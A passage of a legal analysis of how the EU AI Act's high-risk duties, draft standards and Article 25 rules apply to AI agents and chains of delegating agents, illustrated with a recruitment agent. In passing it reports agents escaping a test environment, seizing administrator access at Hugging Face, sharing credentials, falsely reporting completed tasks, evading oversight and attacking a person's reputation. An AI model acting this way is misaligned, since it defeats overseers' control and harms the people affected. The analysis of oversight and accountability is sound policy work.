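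Another objection is that the trigger would abandon technology neutrality, the principle that the law should regulate what people use a system for and not how it works. That would be a serious problem if the law named "AI agents", since the term has no settled meaning and developers could soon be building something different. A test based on permissions and effects avoids most of this problem because it applies to any AI system that can delete a database. The Act also already departs from classification by use by imposing extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them.

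Companies could also design around the trigger. A provider could sell an agent that can only read data and let customers switch on the other permissions. It could divide risky actions among several agents, or add an approval button that busy employees press without looking. The Commission's draft suggests responses to the last two tactics. Authorities could combine the permissions of linked agents, as the draft does with their purposes, and they could refuse to lower an agent's class just because a person formally approves its actions.

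Permissions that the customer grants are the hardest problem. Under the Act, a provider is supposed to classify its system before selling it, but the provider often cannot know which servers or accounts a customer will connect. Lawmakers could make the customer responsible for classifying the agent as configured. That classification would better reflect the agent's actual access, but the change would move the Act further from product law and burden firms that may understand the agent less well than its maker does. It would also miss any access the agent gains without permission. The agents that broke into Hugging Face obtained administrator-level access by themselves, so a classification based on their original permissions would have underestimated what they could do.

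Providers can also avoid the present test, because an agent's class depends on a description the provider writes. An authority that doubts the stated purpose has to work from sales material and instructions, most of which the provider also wrote. Permissions at least leave a technical record that the authority can compare with what the provider or customer has declared.

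## Whether the high-risk duties work for agents

Agents that screen CVs or trigger a safe stop in an electricity grid will have to meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements from 2 December 2027. Before selling such an agent, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the agent meets the requirements on risk management, logs, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Providers can usually do this check themselves. Organisations that use the agent have separate, much lighter duties.

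Lawmakers wrote the requirements in general terms, so none of them excludes agents. But they are hard to meet when a system takes many actions between human decisions and may behave differently after six months of use.

### Risk management

Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk management system throughout the AI system's life, identifying and reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and continuing to review the results. Gardhouse and colleagues think this suits agents better than a single test before sale, because agents often fail only once they interact with others. They give the example of German petrol stations, where pricing algorithms colluded to raise margins. Testing one algorithm on its own would probably have missed this.

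Under Article 9(3), however, the duty covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by supplying technical information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this leaves out harm from interactions that no provider foresaw. Their argument holds for another company's agent, which the provider cannot redesign. But a provider knows its own agent will contact other systems and can limit how often the agent does so.

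A second limit is the kind of harm covered. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a standard for Article 9 and released a draft, *AI Risk Management* (2026), for comment in May. The draft covers damage to property, data or critical infrastructure only when it can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. If a recruitment agent sends so many requests to a job board that the site goes offline for a day, the agent's provider would have to consider applicants who might miss a deadline, but not the job board's lost income.

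The draft also requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but it doesn't specify an acceptable level. Two providers of similar agents could therefore reach different conclusions and both follow the standard.

Nannini and colleagues consider the provider's basic task to be a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, its data flows, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. The provider could start there, then record the worst plausible result of each action and whether anyone can reverse it. The inventory gets harder to complete when an agent hands work to other agents. According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42005, the international standard for AI impact assessments, has no method for including the people those other agents affect.

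### Logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that the provider and the authorities can trace what happened. For a tool that ranks applicants, a log might contain the CV, the score and the time. An agent's log needs much more, and Nannini and colleagues recommend recording each use of a tool, the agent's permissions, the data it accessed, the outcome, and whether a person or the agent initiated the action.

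The log should come from the software that carries out the agent's commands, because the agent's own account of its work can be wrong. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported completing tasks when the state of the computer system showed that they had not.

The draft logging standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), fits agents fairly well. It has separate requirements for events that may indicate a substantial modification and for events that help the deployer monitor the system, and providers are expected to keep reassessing which events to log. *Two standards, one architecture*, by the standards specialist Smith (2026), explains that the draft builds on ISO/IEC 24970, a more technical international standard. Neither standard was final in June 2026.

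Logging is probably the easiest duty for an agent's provider to meet, because every command already passes through software that can record it. Reading the logs is harder, as Hugging Face found after the July intrusion. A company's log also covers only its own systems, so it shows what another company's agent answered but not why.

### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

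- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

Gardhouse and colleagues object that this list assumes people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and then halt or undo its actions. The objection is stronger for some agents than for others. A recruitment agent works fast because its provider chose to let it, and the provider could meet the duty by having the agent hold rejection emails until a recruiter has looked at them, although this would take longer. But an agent that protects an electricity grid may have to act within a fraction of a second, and waiting for a person could cause the damage it is meant to prevent.

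The Act allows for this difference. Oversight has to match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider has to enable the listed abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the Act does not require a person to approve every action.

Germany's standards institute, DIN, published its version of the draft standard on oversight, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), in August. The draft has clauses on how quickly a person has to react, cases where real-time intervention is technically infeasible, and overloaded supervisors. It divides oversight measures into reviews after the event, interventions after an alert, and continuous monitoring. Nannini and colleagues argue that a review after the event is not enough if an action is irreversible and the remaining risk would be unacceptable. In such cases, somebody has to be able to intervene before the agent acts.

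They also point out that a model may have learned to evade oversight, either from examples in its training data or because its training rewarded evasion. Telling the model not to evade oversight is therefore unreliable, and the provider has to put the controls outside the model. This risk should be taken seriously, because OpenAI's agents left a test environment meant to keep them offline.

Oversight can also fail because of the person doing it. If an agent proposes 300 rejections an hour, the recruiter formally in charge of the decisions has 12 seconds for each, which is too little time to read the CV. Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink, who warns that such a person may become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent. The draft standard includes testing for automation bias. A provider could do this by planting obviously wrong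 rejections and counting how many the recruiters catch.

### The stop button and the safe state

The stop button must halt the system "in a safe state". A saw is safe once its blade has stopped, but an agent stopped partway through a task may not be. Suppose an agent at an electricity company has disconnected one power line and is about to connect another. If the operator presses the button at that moment, a district stays without power. The system is in a safe state only before the first step and after the second, so the provider has to design the button to complete the switch or undo it.

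Stopping the model may also fail to stop what the agent has already started, such as a script, a job scheduled for the next morning or a request to another company. A better stop button would also cancel the agent's passwords and access keys, which would block anything that still depends on them, but it would not recall a request that another company has already accepted.

Reversing an agent's actions is harder still. Gardhouse and colleagues note that a rollback needs a clearly defined safe state to return to, which may not exist after a consequential and irreversible action. If a recruitment agent makes a mistake, the employer can restore a shortlist in seconds and can probably recover a deleted CV from a backup. The employer can also write to a wrongly rejected applicant and reopen the application, but by then the applicant may have accepted another job.

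The Act does not explain how a provider should handle irreversible actions. The most sensible reading is that oversight must come before such an action whenever a mistake could seriously harm someone. This need not hold up the agent's whole task. Nannini and colleagues propose software that tracks which steps depend on one another and pauses only those that need the result of the blocked action. For example, while the rejections wait for approval, the agent could keep booking interviews with applicants the recruiter has already chosen.

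### What deployers have to do

Under Article 14, the provider can build an oversight measure into the system or specify it for the deployer to implement. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the necessary training and authority, monitor the system on the basis of the instructions, suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights arises, and keep the logs.

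Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that deployers have little obligation to carry out the oversight that providers must design. They argue that deployers' duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight mechanisms, and that their duty to monitor requires only passive observation. They find this particularly worrying for agents because the deployer decides an agent's tools, permissions and surroundings.

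Their reading is open to challenge. A deployer that ignores an oversight measure described in the instructions is not following the instructions. VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, also says the deployer implements such measures. The draft oversight standard limits the risk that may remain when a measure depends on the deployer, so providers may not be able to leave everything to deployers.

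Even on this reading, the gap remains. An authority can hardly enforce an instruction to "ensure appropriate supervision", and a provider that wants to sell its agent has little reason to write anything stricter. The customer bought the agent to save time, so it has little reason to supervise the agent closely. The most reliable solution is to build the measure into the agent, so that it cannot send a rejection until a named person has confirmed it.

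### Accuracy and robustness

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance throughout the system's life. The provider must also state in the instructions the system's level of accuracy and the method used to measure it.

Accuracy is the hardest of these duties to apply, because it assumes there is a correct answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that distributes scarce housing assistance and has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. No single allocation is correct. A provider could still measure narrower things, such as how often the agent misreads an applicant's income or takes an action it has no permission for. These figures would be useful but would not show whether the agent distributes the assistance well.

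Even the narrower tests are difficult. Nannini and colleagues write that researchers have hardly any validated methods for evaluating groups of agents, partly because tools return different results each time and the agents vary. Results from one workplace may also not hold in another, as with Anthropic's shop. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the planned standards provide metrics and methods but no threshold at which a system is accurate enough to sell.

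The robustness duty fits agents better. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Gardhouse and colleagues object that the Act concentrates on backups and fail-safe plans and, for systems that keep learning, on biased outputs that influence later ones. In their view, this leaves out agents whose goals change or that reach a goal in ways nobody intended. But under the Act, backups are only one way a provider "may" achieve robustness, so an authority could reasonably demand more from the provider of an agent.

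On cybersecurity, the draft standard deals mainly with older threats. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) has about eleven pages of measures against threats such as poisoned training data, manipulated inputs and theft of confidential data. Its clause on generative AI, which includes the language models that agents run on, is about one page long. However, Nannini and colleagues report that the January 2026 working draft identified open-ended code execution as a risk and gave the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them.

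### Runtime drift and substantial modification

A conformity assessment examines an agent before sale, but the agent's behaviour may change during use through memory, new tools or feedback. The legal question is when this change, called runtime drift, becomes a "substantial modification" that requires a new conformity assessment.

Under Article 3(23), a change is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The table applies this definition to a recruitment agent, using Nannini and colleagues' distinctions where they cover the case.

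| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent picks a different tool from its documented list | No, if the provider tested and documented this behaviour |
| The agent uses information from earlier in the same task | No, on the same condition |
| The provider retrains the model on customers' data | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| The provider replaces the underlying model | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
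| The employer connects a tool for sending contracts | Only if the change was unplanned and affects compliance or the purpose |
| Memory built up over months changes how the agent ranks applicants | Unclear, and hard to detect |

If the employer's new tool does count as a substantial modification, the employer becomes the provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. Many employers would not expect adding a tool to have this effect. A provider might try to avoid new assessments by declaring at the start that its agent "learns from use". This should not work. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider must have tested the behaviour and assessed its risks, not just mentioned it.

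Gradual change is the hardest case. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its non-binding handbook on EU product rules, treats a software update as a substantial modification if three conditions are met: the update changes the product's functions or performance in a way the first risk assessment did not anticipate, it creates a new hazard or raises the risk, and somebody then supplies the product or puts it into service. Nannini and colleagues explain that this test suits an update released on a particular day. An agent with a growing memory changes a little each week, and nobody supplies anything new. They consider this mismatch the deepest tension in the current rules. The AI Act's definition is somewhat more helpful because it does not depend on a new sale, but somebody must still decide when the change happened.

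To decide that, the provider has to distinguish drift from ordinary variation. Suppose a recruitment agent took an unauthorised action in 1% of test tasks before sale. Six months later, the provider repeats the test with 100 tasks and finds three such actions. This could be chance, because an unchanged agent would produce three or more about 8% of the time. If the provider finds the same rate in 1,000 tasks, or 30 such actions, chance is practically ruled out. Reliable detection therefore takes large, repeated tests. The provider also has to test the agent with the memory it has built up at each customer, which may contain confidential information about applicants.

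Nannini and colleagues recommend saving regular snapshots of the agent's memory, tools and rules, comparing its behaviour with the results of the first assessment, and starting a reassessment when the difference exceeds a set threshold. They argue that without such records nobody can tell whether a substantial modification has occurred. They conclude that, under current law, high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot be placed on the EU market.

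The claim about timing is wrong, because the high-risk requirements did not apply when the paper came out in April 2026 and still don't. These requirements therefore don't stop a company from selling such an agent today. The paper notes elsewhere that they bind systems placed on the market after the relevant dates. It is also doubtful whether a growing memory counts as the kind of design change that would end the exemption for agents already on sale.

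The conclusion is more convincing as a prediction for December 2027. A provider has to show that its agent complies, and can hardly do so without knowing whether the agent still behaves as it did in the assessment. But the Act requires appropriate levels of performance and proportionate oversight, not the detection of every change, so an authority could accept good sampling. The conclusion also applies only to drift that nobody can trace. A provider can erase an agent's memory after each task, fix its list of tools and freeze the model. This would make the agent less useful, but the provider could then assess it much like other software.

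### Serious incidents

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents with high-risk systems to the authorities. Damage to third-party systems can count even if nobody is hurt, because the definition in Article 3(49) includes serious harm to property. It is less clear whether deleted data counts as property. The draft risk management standard lists data as an example of property, but it cannot settle what the Act means.

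The definition is stricter for critical infrastructure, where the disruption must be both serious and irreversible. A power cut that ends after a day might not qualify on that ground, but the provider would still have to report it if it had seriously harmed somebody's health or property.

Indirect causes count too, so the lost prescription in the earlier example could qualify if the patient became seriously ill and the agent that started the chain of events was high-risk. But the provider must report only once it has established a causal link to its system or, under Article 73(2), a reasonable likelihood of one. Gardhouse and colleagues expect this to be hard to establish for agents, because the model, tools and settings may combine to cause harm, with the evidence spread across several companies.

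The provider may not hear of the harm, because the pharmacy does not know whose agent caused its problem. The provider must investigate after an incident, but Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement to report the results. Makers of the most capable models have separate reporting duties.

The duties also treat property inconsistently. A provider may have to report serious damage to another company's database, but under the draft standard for Article 9 it need not plan for such damage unless people could suffer as a result. If this remains in the final standard, a provider could follow the standard and still be unprepared for an incident it has to report.

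### The state of the harmonised standards

A harmonised standard is a European technical standard that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the presumption applies only after the Commission has checked whether the finished standard reflects the Act and published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

CEN-CENELEC adopted the quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. It is still the only one of the main standards that is finished. In June, the standard's entry in CEN's catalogue, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), still gave its status under the AI Act as "Not Harmonized". Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists the risk management and logging standards as still in development. The comment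 period on the draft oversight standard ended only on 7 October, according to DIN.

The standards bodies have shortened their procedure to catch up. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the final vote if the public consultation goes well, and that the committee will deal with the comments in the next version. The law firm CMS reports that critics think this weakens the principle of consensus. The shorter procedure could also delay improvements for agents, since a good suggestion might not appear in the first edition. The target was the end of 2026, but the Commission still has to review the standards, so providers are unlikely to have a full set with legal effect by then.

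None of the draft standards on risk management, logging, oversight and cybersecurity has a clause specifically about agents. Nannini and colleagues see this as consistent with the Act, which regulates systems whatever their architecture. Gardhouse and Oueslati want the Commission to ensure that the standards address agents explicitly. Their priorities are how to oversee autonomous agents, manage the data agents collect continuously, and judge performance on open-ended tasks. The oversight draft already partly addresses the first of these with a clause on what happens when intervention is infeasible.

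### Proposed changes to the duties

One proposal is to require human approval for certain types of action. If an agent takes 1,000 actions a day and a person needs two minutes to check each one, checking them all would take more than 33 hours. If only 30 are irreversible, checking those would take one hour. Nannini and colleagues would go further and set the level of oversight for each action as it arises, for example by sending a credit decision to a person if the score is close to the threshold. This would be more precise, but they acknowledge that no existing software does it fully. A fixed list of action types is easier to inspect but would miss harm that builds up through many small steps that each look harmless.

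Hard limits on permissions may be a better use of effort. A written instruction not to delete files works only if the model follows it, whereas an agent whose connection to the file system has no delete command cannot delete anything through that connection. Nannini and colleagues also recommend giving an agent credentials only for the action it is about to take. They argue that Article 15 already requires such limits for high-risk agents. The limits take engineering work and make agents less flexible, because somebody has to decide in advance what each task needs. Narrower permissions might have prevented the Kiro outage, since Amazon said that the engineer's access was broader than expected. But an agent can still do harm with the permissions it has, and it can break through badly secured limits, as happened at Hugging Face.

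Automatic halts would stop an agent after a set number of errors or messages, like the controls on trading algorithms. Gardhouse and colleagues note that someone has to specify the triggers in advance, which is difficult when an agent faces new situations. A false alarm can do damage if it stops the agent halfway through a task, so a duty to install halts makes sense only if it comes with a defined safe state.

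Lawmakers could also require deployers to rehearse restoring the systems their agents act on from a backup at regular intervals, and to record how long this takes. EU law already requires banks to test how well their systems withstand disruption. For other companies, the main costs would be storage and staff time. Unlike approvals and halts, rehearsals help even when nobody foresaw the mistake, but only if a backup can repair the damage.

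Continuous monitoring is the only one of these measures that deals directly with drift. It is also likely to be the most expensive, because the provider has to repeat large tests and have people examine the alerts. It can intrude on the privacy of employees and applicants whose data passes through the agent. Using a second AI model as the monitor would reduce the work, but that model may miss the same problems as the first.

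There is a good case for putting most of this into standards rather than new law. Articles 14 and 15 are already broad enough to support permission limits and approval before irreversible actions, and a committee can revise a standard without reopening the Act. New duties would also meet resistance. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act already demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Digital Omnibus only postponed the problem. A standard can address part of this criticism by requiring the expensive measures only where an agent can do serious and irreversible harm.

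The process for writing the standards is a weakness. Gardhouse and colleagues write that the committee's members come largely from industry and that few academics or civil society groups take part in practice. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). If the process fails, the Commission can issue binding "common specifications" instead.

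Standards also cannot create duties that the Act lacks. They cannot require deployers to carry out oversight if Article 26 does not, or make Article 9 protect the owner of a damaged database when the loss affects nobody's health, safety or rights. Article 26 could be fixed fairly cheaply by adding a sentence that requires deployers to implement the oversight measures in the provider's instructions. Extending Article 9 to serious property damage would cost providers more, but it would make them plan for harm they already have to report.

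## Who is responsible when agents delegate to other agents

The AI Act can divide duties between providers and deployers only if it is clear which company has which role. For most software, companies settle these roles before anyone uses the product. For example, a company that builds a recruitment tool chooses a language model, a cloud host and data sources, signs contracts with these suppliers, checks the finished tool and sells it to employers.

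Each company in this chain depends on information from the others. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the model's maker usually has the most technical expertise, while the software company and the employer know more about how people use the tool. The model's maker cannot foresee every risk from a particular combination of tools and surroundings, so the other companies have to keep managing risks after the maker has done its part.

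Supply chains are often less orderly than this, even without agents. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche) argues that the Act assumes a largely linear chain, whereas real AI development is more fluid. For example, many companies use a model through a cloud service. Such a company has a contract with the cloud service but may have none with the model's maker (Schnurr, 2026, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*).

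Agents complicate matters further because they can choose their suppliers while they work. According to Schnurr, an agent connects to an outside web service only during use, so the service's operator may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system.

### A recruitment chain with four companies

Suppose an employer uses a recruitment agent, licensed from a software company, to hire a warehouse manager. The recruitment agent asks a search company's agent to find candidates, sends the six best names to a background-check company's agent, and then has a scheduling company's agent book interviews with those who pass.

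If the software company chose these three helpers when it designed the product, it could sign contracts with their makers, test the combination and describe it in the technical documentation. But the recruitment agent might instead pick its helpers from an online directory each time it runs, using one checking company on Monday and another on Tuesday.

| Agent | Provider | Deployer | Agreement covering this use |
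|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment agent | Software company | Employer | Licence between the two |
| Search agent | Search company | Employer or search company | None |
| Background-check agent | Checking company | Employer or checking company | None, or standard terms that the recruitment agent accepted |
| Scheduling agent | Scheduling company | Employer or scheduling company | The employer's calendar subscription, which does not mention recruitment |

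It is unclear who the deployers of the three helpers are. The recruitment agent called them on the employer's behalf, which suggests that the employer is using them under its own authority. But a checking company that runs its agent on its own servers and sells only the finished report looks more like a business using its own tool. It would then be both provider and deployer, and the employer would just be its customer.

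The Commission's draft guidelines would treat linked agents that serve one high-risk purpose as a single system, but that system still needs a provider. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) finds it unclear how to divide responsibility between the makers of the parts and the company that coordinates them.

Suppose the background-check agent confuses a candidate with a namesake who has a fraud conviction, and the recruitment agent drops her. If she asks for an explanation under Article 86, the employer can tell her that a background check counted against her. But neither the employer nor the software company, which tested its product without the background-check agent, has instructions, accuracy figures or logs for that agent. The checking company may have logs, but it doesn't know that somebody lost a job interview because of its report.

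Problems can also arise without any such mistake. Schnurr describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates how risky an operation is for a patient, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the first vendor recalibrates its system as planned in its original assessment, the update is probably not a substantial modification. But the alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the alarm system. The hospital's vendors could at least agree to warn one another about updates, whereas a search company cannot warn a software company it doesn't know about.

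### How a company becomes a provider under Article 25

Article 25 contains the Act's main rules for moving duties from one company to another. A deployer, distributor, importer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does one of three things:

- it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- it substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk;
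- it changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Rebranding is the easiest case to recognise. If the employer sells the recruitment agent to other firms under its own name, it becomes the provider, although it and the software company can agree to divide the work differently. Merely calling another company's agent is not rebranding.

Substantial modification is harder to judge. Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking outside applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later feeds it performance reviews and attendance data to assess existing staff for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. He thinks this is probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only extends the tool to all its vacancies, retrains it on the past year's applications or lowers the cut-off for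 the shortlist.

An agent that picks new helpers changes part of the system every time it runs. The software company can plan for this in the first conformity assessment by testing how the agent selects helpers and limiting which ones it can choose, but the assessment is unlikely to cover a helper that did not exist at the time. Schnurr suggests that authorities could require a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. A similar check could cover the helpers an agent has used in the past few months.

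A system's purpose can change without any technical change. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general chat system to build a tool that filters CVs, and so becomes the provider of a high-risk system. He is less sure whether an employer becomes a provider when it gives all its staff a general assistant and the HR department uses it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. If it did, many ordinary employers would become providers.

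The rule fits worst when no person decides on the new purpose. Schnurr calls it "not well-suited" to agents whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour. Suppose the recruitment agent asks a general search agent to rank people for the warehouse job. The search agent now does high-risk work that its maker never intended, but nobody at the employer or the software company chose this. The software company is the most sensible one to hold the provider's duties, because it built a recruitment product and let it choose other agents to use. But a court could also decide that the employer changed the purpose, since the agent was working for it, or that nobody did.

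### What the original provider has to hand over

Once a new provider takes over, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. Under Article 25(2) it must still cooperate closely with the new one. The European Parliament and Council made this duty more specific in the Digital Omnibus. Where relevant, the original provider must now:

- supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies;
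- inform the new provider about known limitations and the ways in which the system fails;
- give the new provider targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

The amendments also allow authorities to fine companies for breaching Article 25(2) or the rules on suppliers in Article 25(4).

The cooperation duty does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sells a general search agent and tells its customers not to use it for recruitment. But the same instruction also helps keep the agent out of the high-risk class, so the company can avoid both the high-risk duties and the duty to help a customer that ignores the instruction. That customer must then assess a system whose inner workings it may be unable to inspect.

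Schnurr asks where such a restriction must appear and whether the provider must also enforce it by technical means. Both questions remain open under the amended text.

The original provider may also be unaware that it has to cooperate. Schnurr finds no rule directly requiring a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. The new provider must register a high-risk system in an EU database, where the original provider might see it, but a company with thousands of customers can hardly follow what each does with its service. In the recruitment chain, even the employer might not realise there is anything to report.

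### Agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) applies even if the provider stays the same. It requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, model, tool, service, component or process used in it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that make tools, services, processes or components public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

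This could work well when the helpers are chosen in advance. The software company could ask the checking company how often its agent mixes up people with common names, and require it to keep logs for a set time and give notice before updates.

When the agent picks a helper during use, nobody negotiates terms. Schnurr considers a written agreement particularly hard to obtain in this situation and calls it an open question whether such services are exempt. Most would not qualify for the open-source exemption, because a service that is free to use does not necessarily have an open-source licence. Having the agent accept the helper's standard terms on the employer's behalf does little to help, because those terms would bind the employer, while Article 25(4) requires an agreement with the software company.

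If the paragraph is read to cover every service an agent calls, the operator of a railway timetable could acquire duties without knowing it. Reading it to cover only services that the provider selected in advance could let a software company avoid it by having its agent do the selecting. It would be more sensible to expect the company to restrict its agent to helpers with which it has an agreement, at least for tasks that influence who gets the job, so the background check would need an agreement but the railway timetable would not.

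The new fines are a reason to put the burden on the software company. They apply to "providers and operators", and a website that supplies only data is probably neither, so an authority might have nobody else to fine.

The two paragraphs are also inconsistent. A scheduling company that forbids high-risk use is exempt from the cooperation duty in Article 25(2), but Article 25(4) has no such exemption. Schnurr raised this problem in June 2026. Lawmakers adopted new versions of both paragraphs the following month without solving it.

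Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk customers if the suppliers' duties are vague or excessive, or if they fear for their trade secrets. The risk is plausible, though companies that sell AI services have an interest in stressing it. CERRE, the think tank behind his papers, lists Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft among the members that supported or contributed to the project.

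The Commission has promised to clarify these rules with guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, according to its statement reproduced in European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* reports that the guidelines were due in 2026, but in June Schnurr still described them as forthcoming. The amended Act requires guidelines on Articles 25 and 26 but sets no date for them.

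Article 25 starts to apply to recruitment systems on 2 December 2027, so the Commission still has time to clarify the rules. Companies designing such systems now need answers sooner, mainly on whether an agent's choice of helper counts as a decision by its provider or its deployer. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms, but these will help only companies that negotiate contracts.

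### The Spanish guidance on data protection

Data protection law already applies and gives a clearer answer. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data is the "controller" and carries the main responsibility. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, published by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) in February 2026, treats an agent as a means of processing data, like any other software.

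Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* distinguishes execution from responsibility. An agent may handle data by itself, but the processing remains legally attributable to the organisation that deploys the agent. In the recruitment chain, that organisation is normally the employer.

An outside company can be a "processor", which handles data on the controller's behalf, or a separate controller. To find out which, the AEPD recommends looking at what role the company would have if no agent were involved. Its examples suggest the following roles for the three helpers:

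- The scheduling company has no role in data protection if it receives only free time slots that it cannot link to anybody. If it receives candidates' names and email addresses, it is a processor.
- The checking company is a processor if it examines the names only on the employer's behalf. If it supplies information from records that it keeps for its own purposes, it is a separate controller.
- The search company is probably a separate controller, because it passes on personal data that it collected itself.

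The employer has to document these data flows, identify each third party and its role, and tell applicants about additional recipients of their data. The GDPR also requires a contract with every processor. If the recruitment agent sends applicants' details to a processor it has just found, the employer may therefore break the law even if the background check is accurate.

The AEPD expects controllers that set up their own agents to determine which services those agents can use, and its suggested measures include service whitelists. It also warns that an agent might give consent or enter into a contract on a user's behalf, by mistake or because an attacker has manipulated it. An employer could therefore end up with an unwanted contract, in addition to lacking one it needs.

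This guidance comes from one national authority, and courts or authorities elsewhere may read the GDPR differently. But its core point is hard to dispute, because the GDPR has no provision for software to bear responsibility. The larger limitation is that the guidance covers only personal data, so it offers little help to a court whose website the background-check agent overloads.

### Helpers that are hard to hold responsible

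Any remedy has to work even for helper agents that the law can barely reach. When a helper is anonymous, the person harmed has nobody to contact, as the programmer Scott Shambaugh found when an OpenClaw agent attacked his reputation.

A company abroad may well come under the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the Act also covers AI systems from outside the EU if people use their output in the EU. But an EU authority can't easily inspect servers on another continent.

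A private individual who runs a helper agent as a hobby isn't a deployer, because the definition excludes personal, non-professional use. The individual might not be a provider either, because, as Schnurr explains, placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if the system is free. The AEPD guidance does not address domestic use of agents.

### Identifiers, signed records and limits on delegation

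An agent identifier is a number that an agent sends with each request. A register links the number to whoever runs the agent. The checking company could then see whose agent had sent the names, and the employer could see who had checked them.

The identifier is useful only if services turn away agents without one. Agents that have escaped from a test, like those that broke into Hugging Face, have no reason to show theirs. The AEPD also warns that a growing number of machine accounts makes it harder to monitor access and withdraw permissions. One identifier per company would be easier to manage than one per agent, but it would not show which of the company's agents caused a problem.

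Signed records of delegated authority would also show what the agent is allowed to do. The employer could sign a digital mandate that permits background checks on six candidates until Friday and forbids payments. It would sign with a secret key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. When the recruitment agent passes on part of the task, it would attach a narrower mandate with its own signature. An investigator could later follow the signatures back to the employer.

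Such a record proves who authorised a task, but it doesn't show whether the helper did it properly. It can also mislead if an agent uses a stolen key. This is a realistic danger, since OpenAI's agents shared credentials on their improvised message boards. In recruitment, the record should contain a reference number instead of the candidate's name, because otherwise every company in the chain would learn whose past the employer was checking.

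Limits on further delegation would keep the chain short enough to check. If each agent may call three helpers, and each of those may call three more, the first agent's task can involve 12 helpers after two steps and 39 after three. An employer or software company could vet three helpers properly, but could hardly vet 39. The GDPR similarly requires a processor to get the controller's authorisation before bringing in another processor.

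A strict limit on delegation would be hard to enforce because nobody outside the checking company can see whether its agent asks another agent to search foreign court records. The limit could also make the result worse if the company has no access to those records itself.

### One lead operator

Lawmakers could instead make one company responsible for the whole chain, whichever agents its own agent delegates to. EU trading rules already take a similar approach. A broker that lets clients trade under its code remains responsible for controlling their orders.

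| Remedy | Anonymous helper | Helper abroad | Helper run by a private individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | Helps only if other agents refuse to work with it | Works if the foreign register is reliable | Works, but may expose the person's identity |
| Signed record | Shows who sent the task, not who received it | Works, but the helper's own logs may be out of reach | Works if the person's software supports it |
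| Limit on delegation | Nobody can check it | Depends mostly on a contract | The person may not know what the agent delegates |
| Lead operator | Still leaves a company answerable | Works if the lead operator is in the EU | Still leaves a company answerable |

Holding the lead operator responsible is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on the helper's cooperation. The other three are still worth having because they help the lead operator find out what went wrong, but they work best among companies that already want to follow the rules.

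The software company makes more sense than the employer as the default lead operator, because it can restrict the choice of helpers for all its customers at once. The employer benefits from the work and is already responsible for the personal data, but an employer with 50 staff cannot judge whether a background-check agent is reliable and may not even see which one its recruitment agent has picked. Responsibility would shift to the employer only if it connects its own helper or switches off the restrictions.

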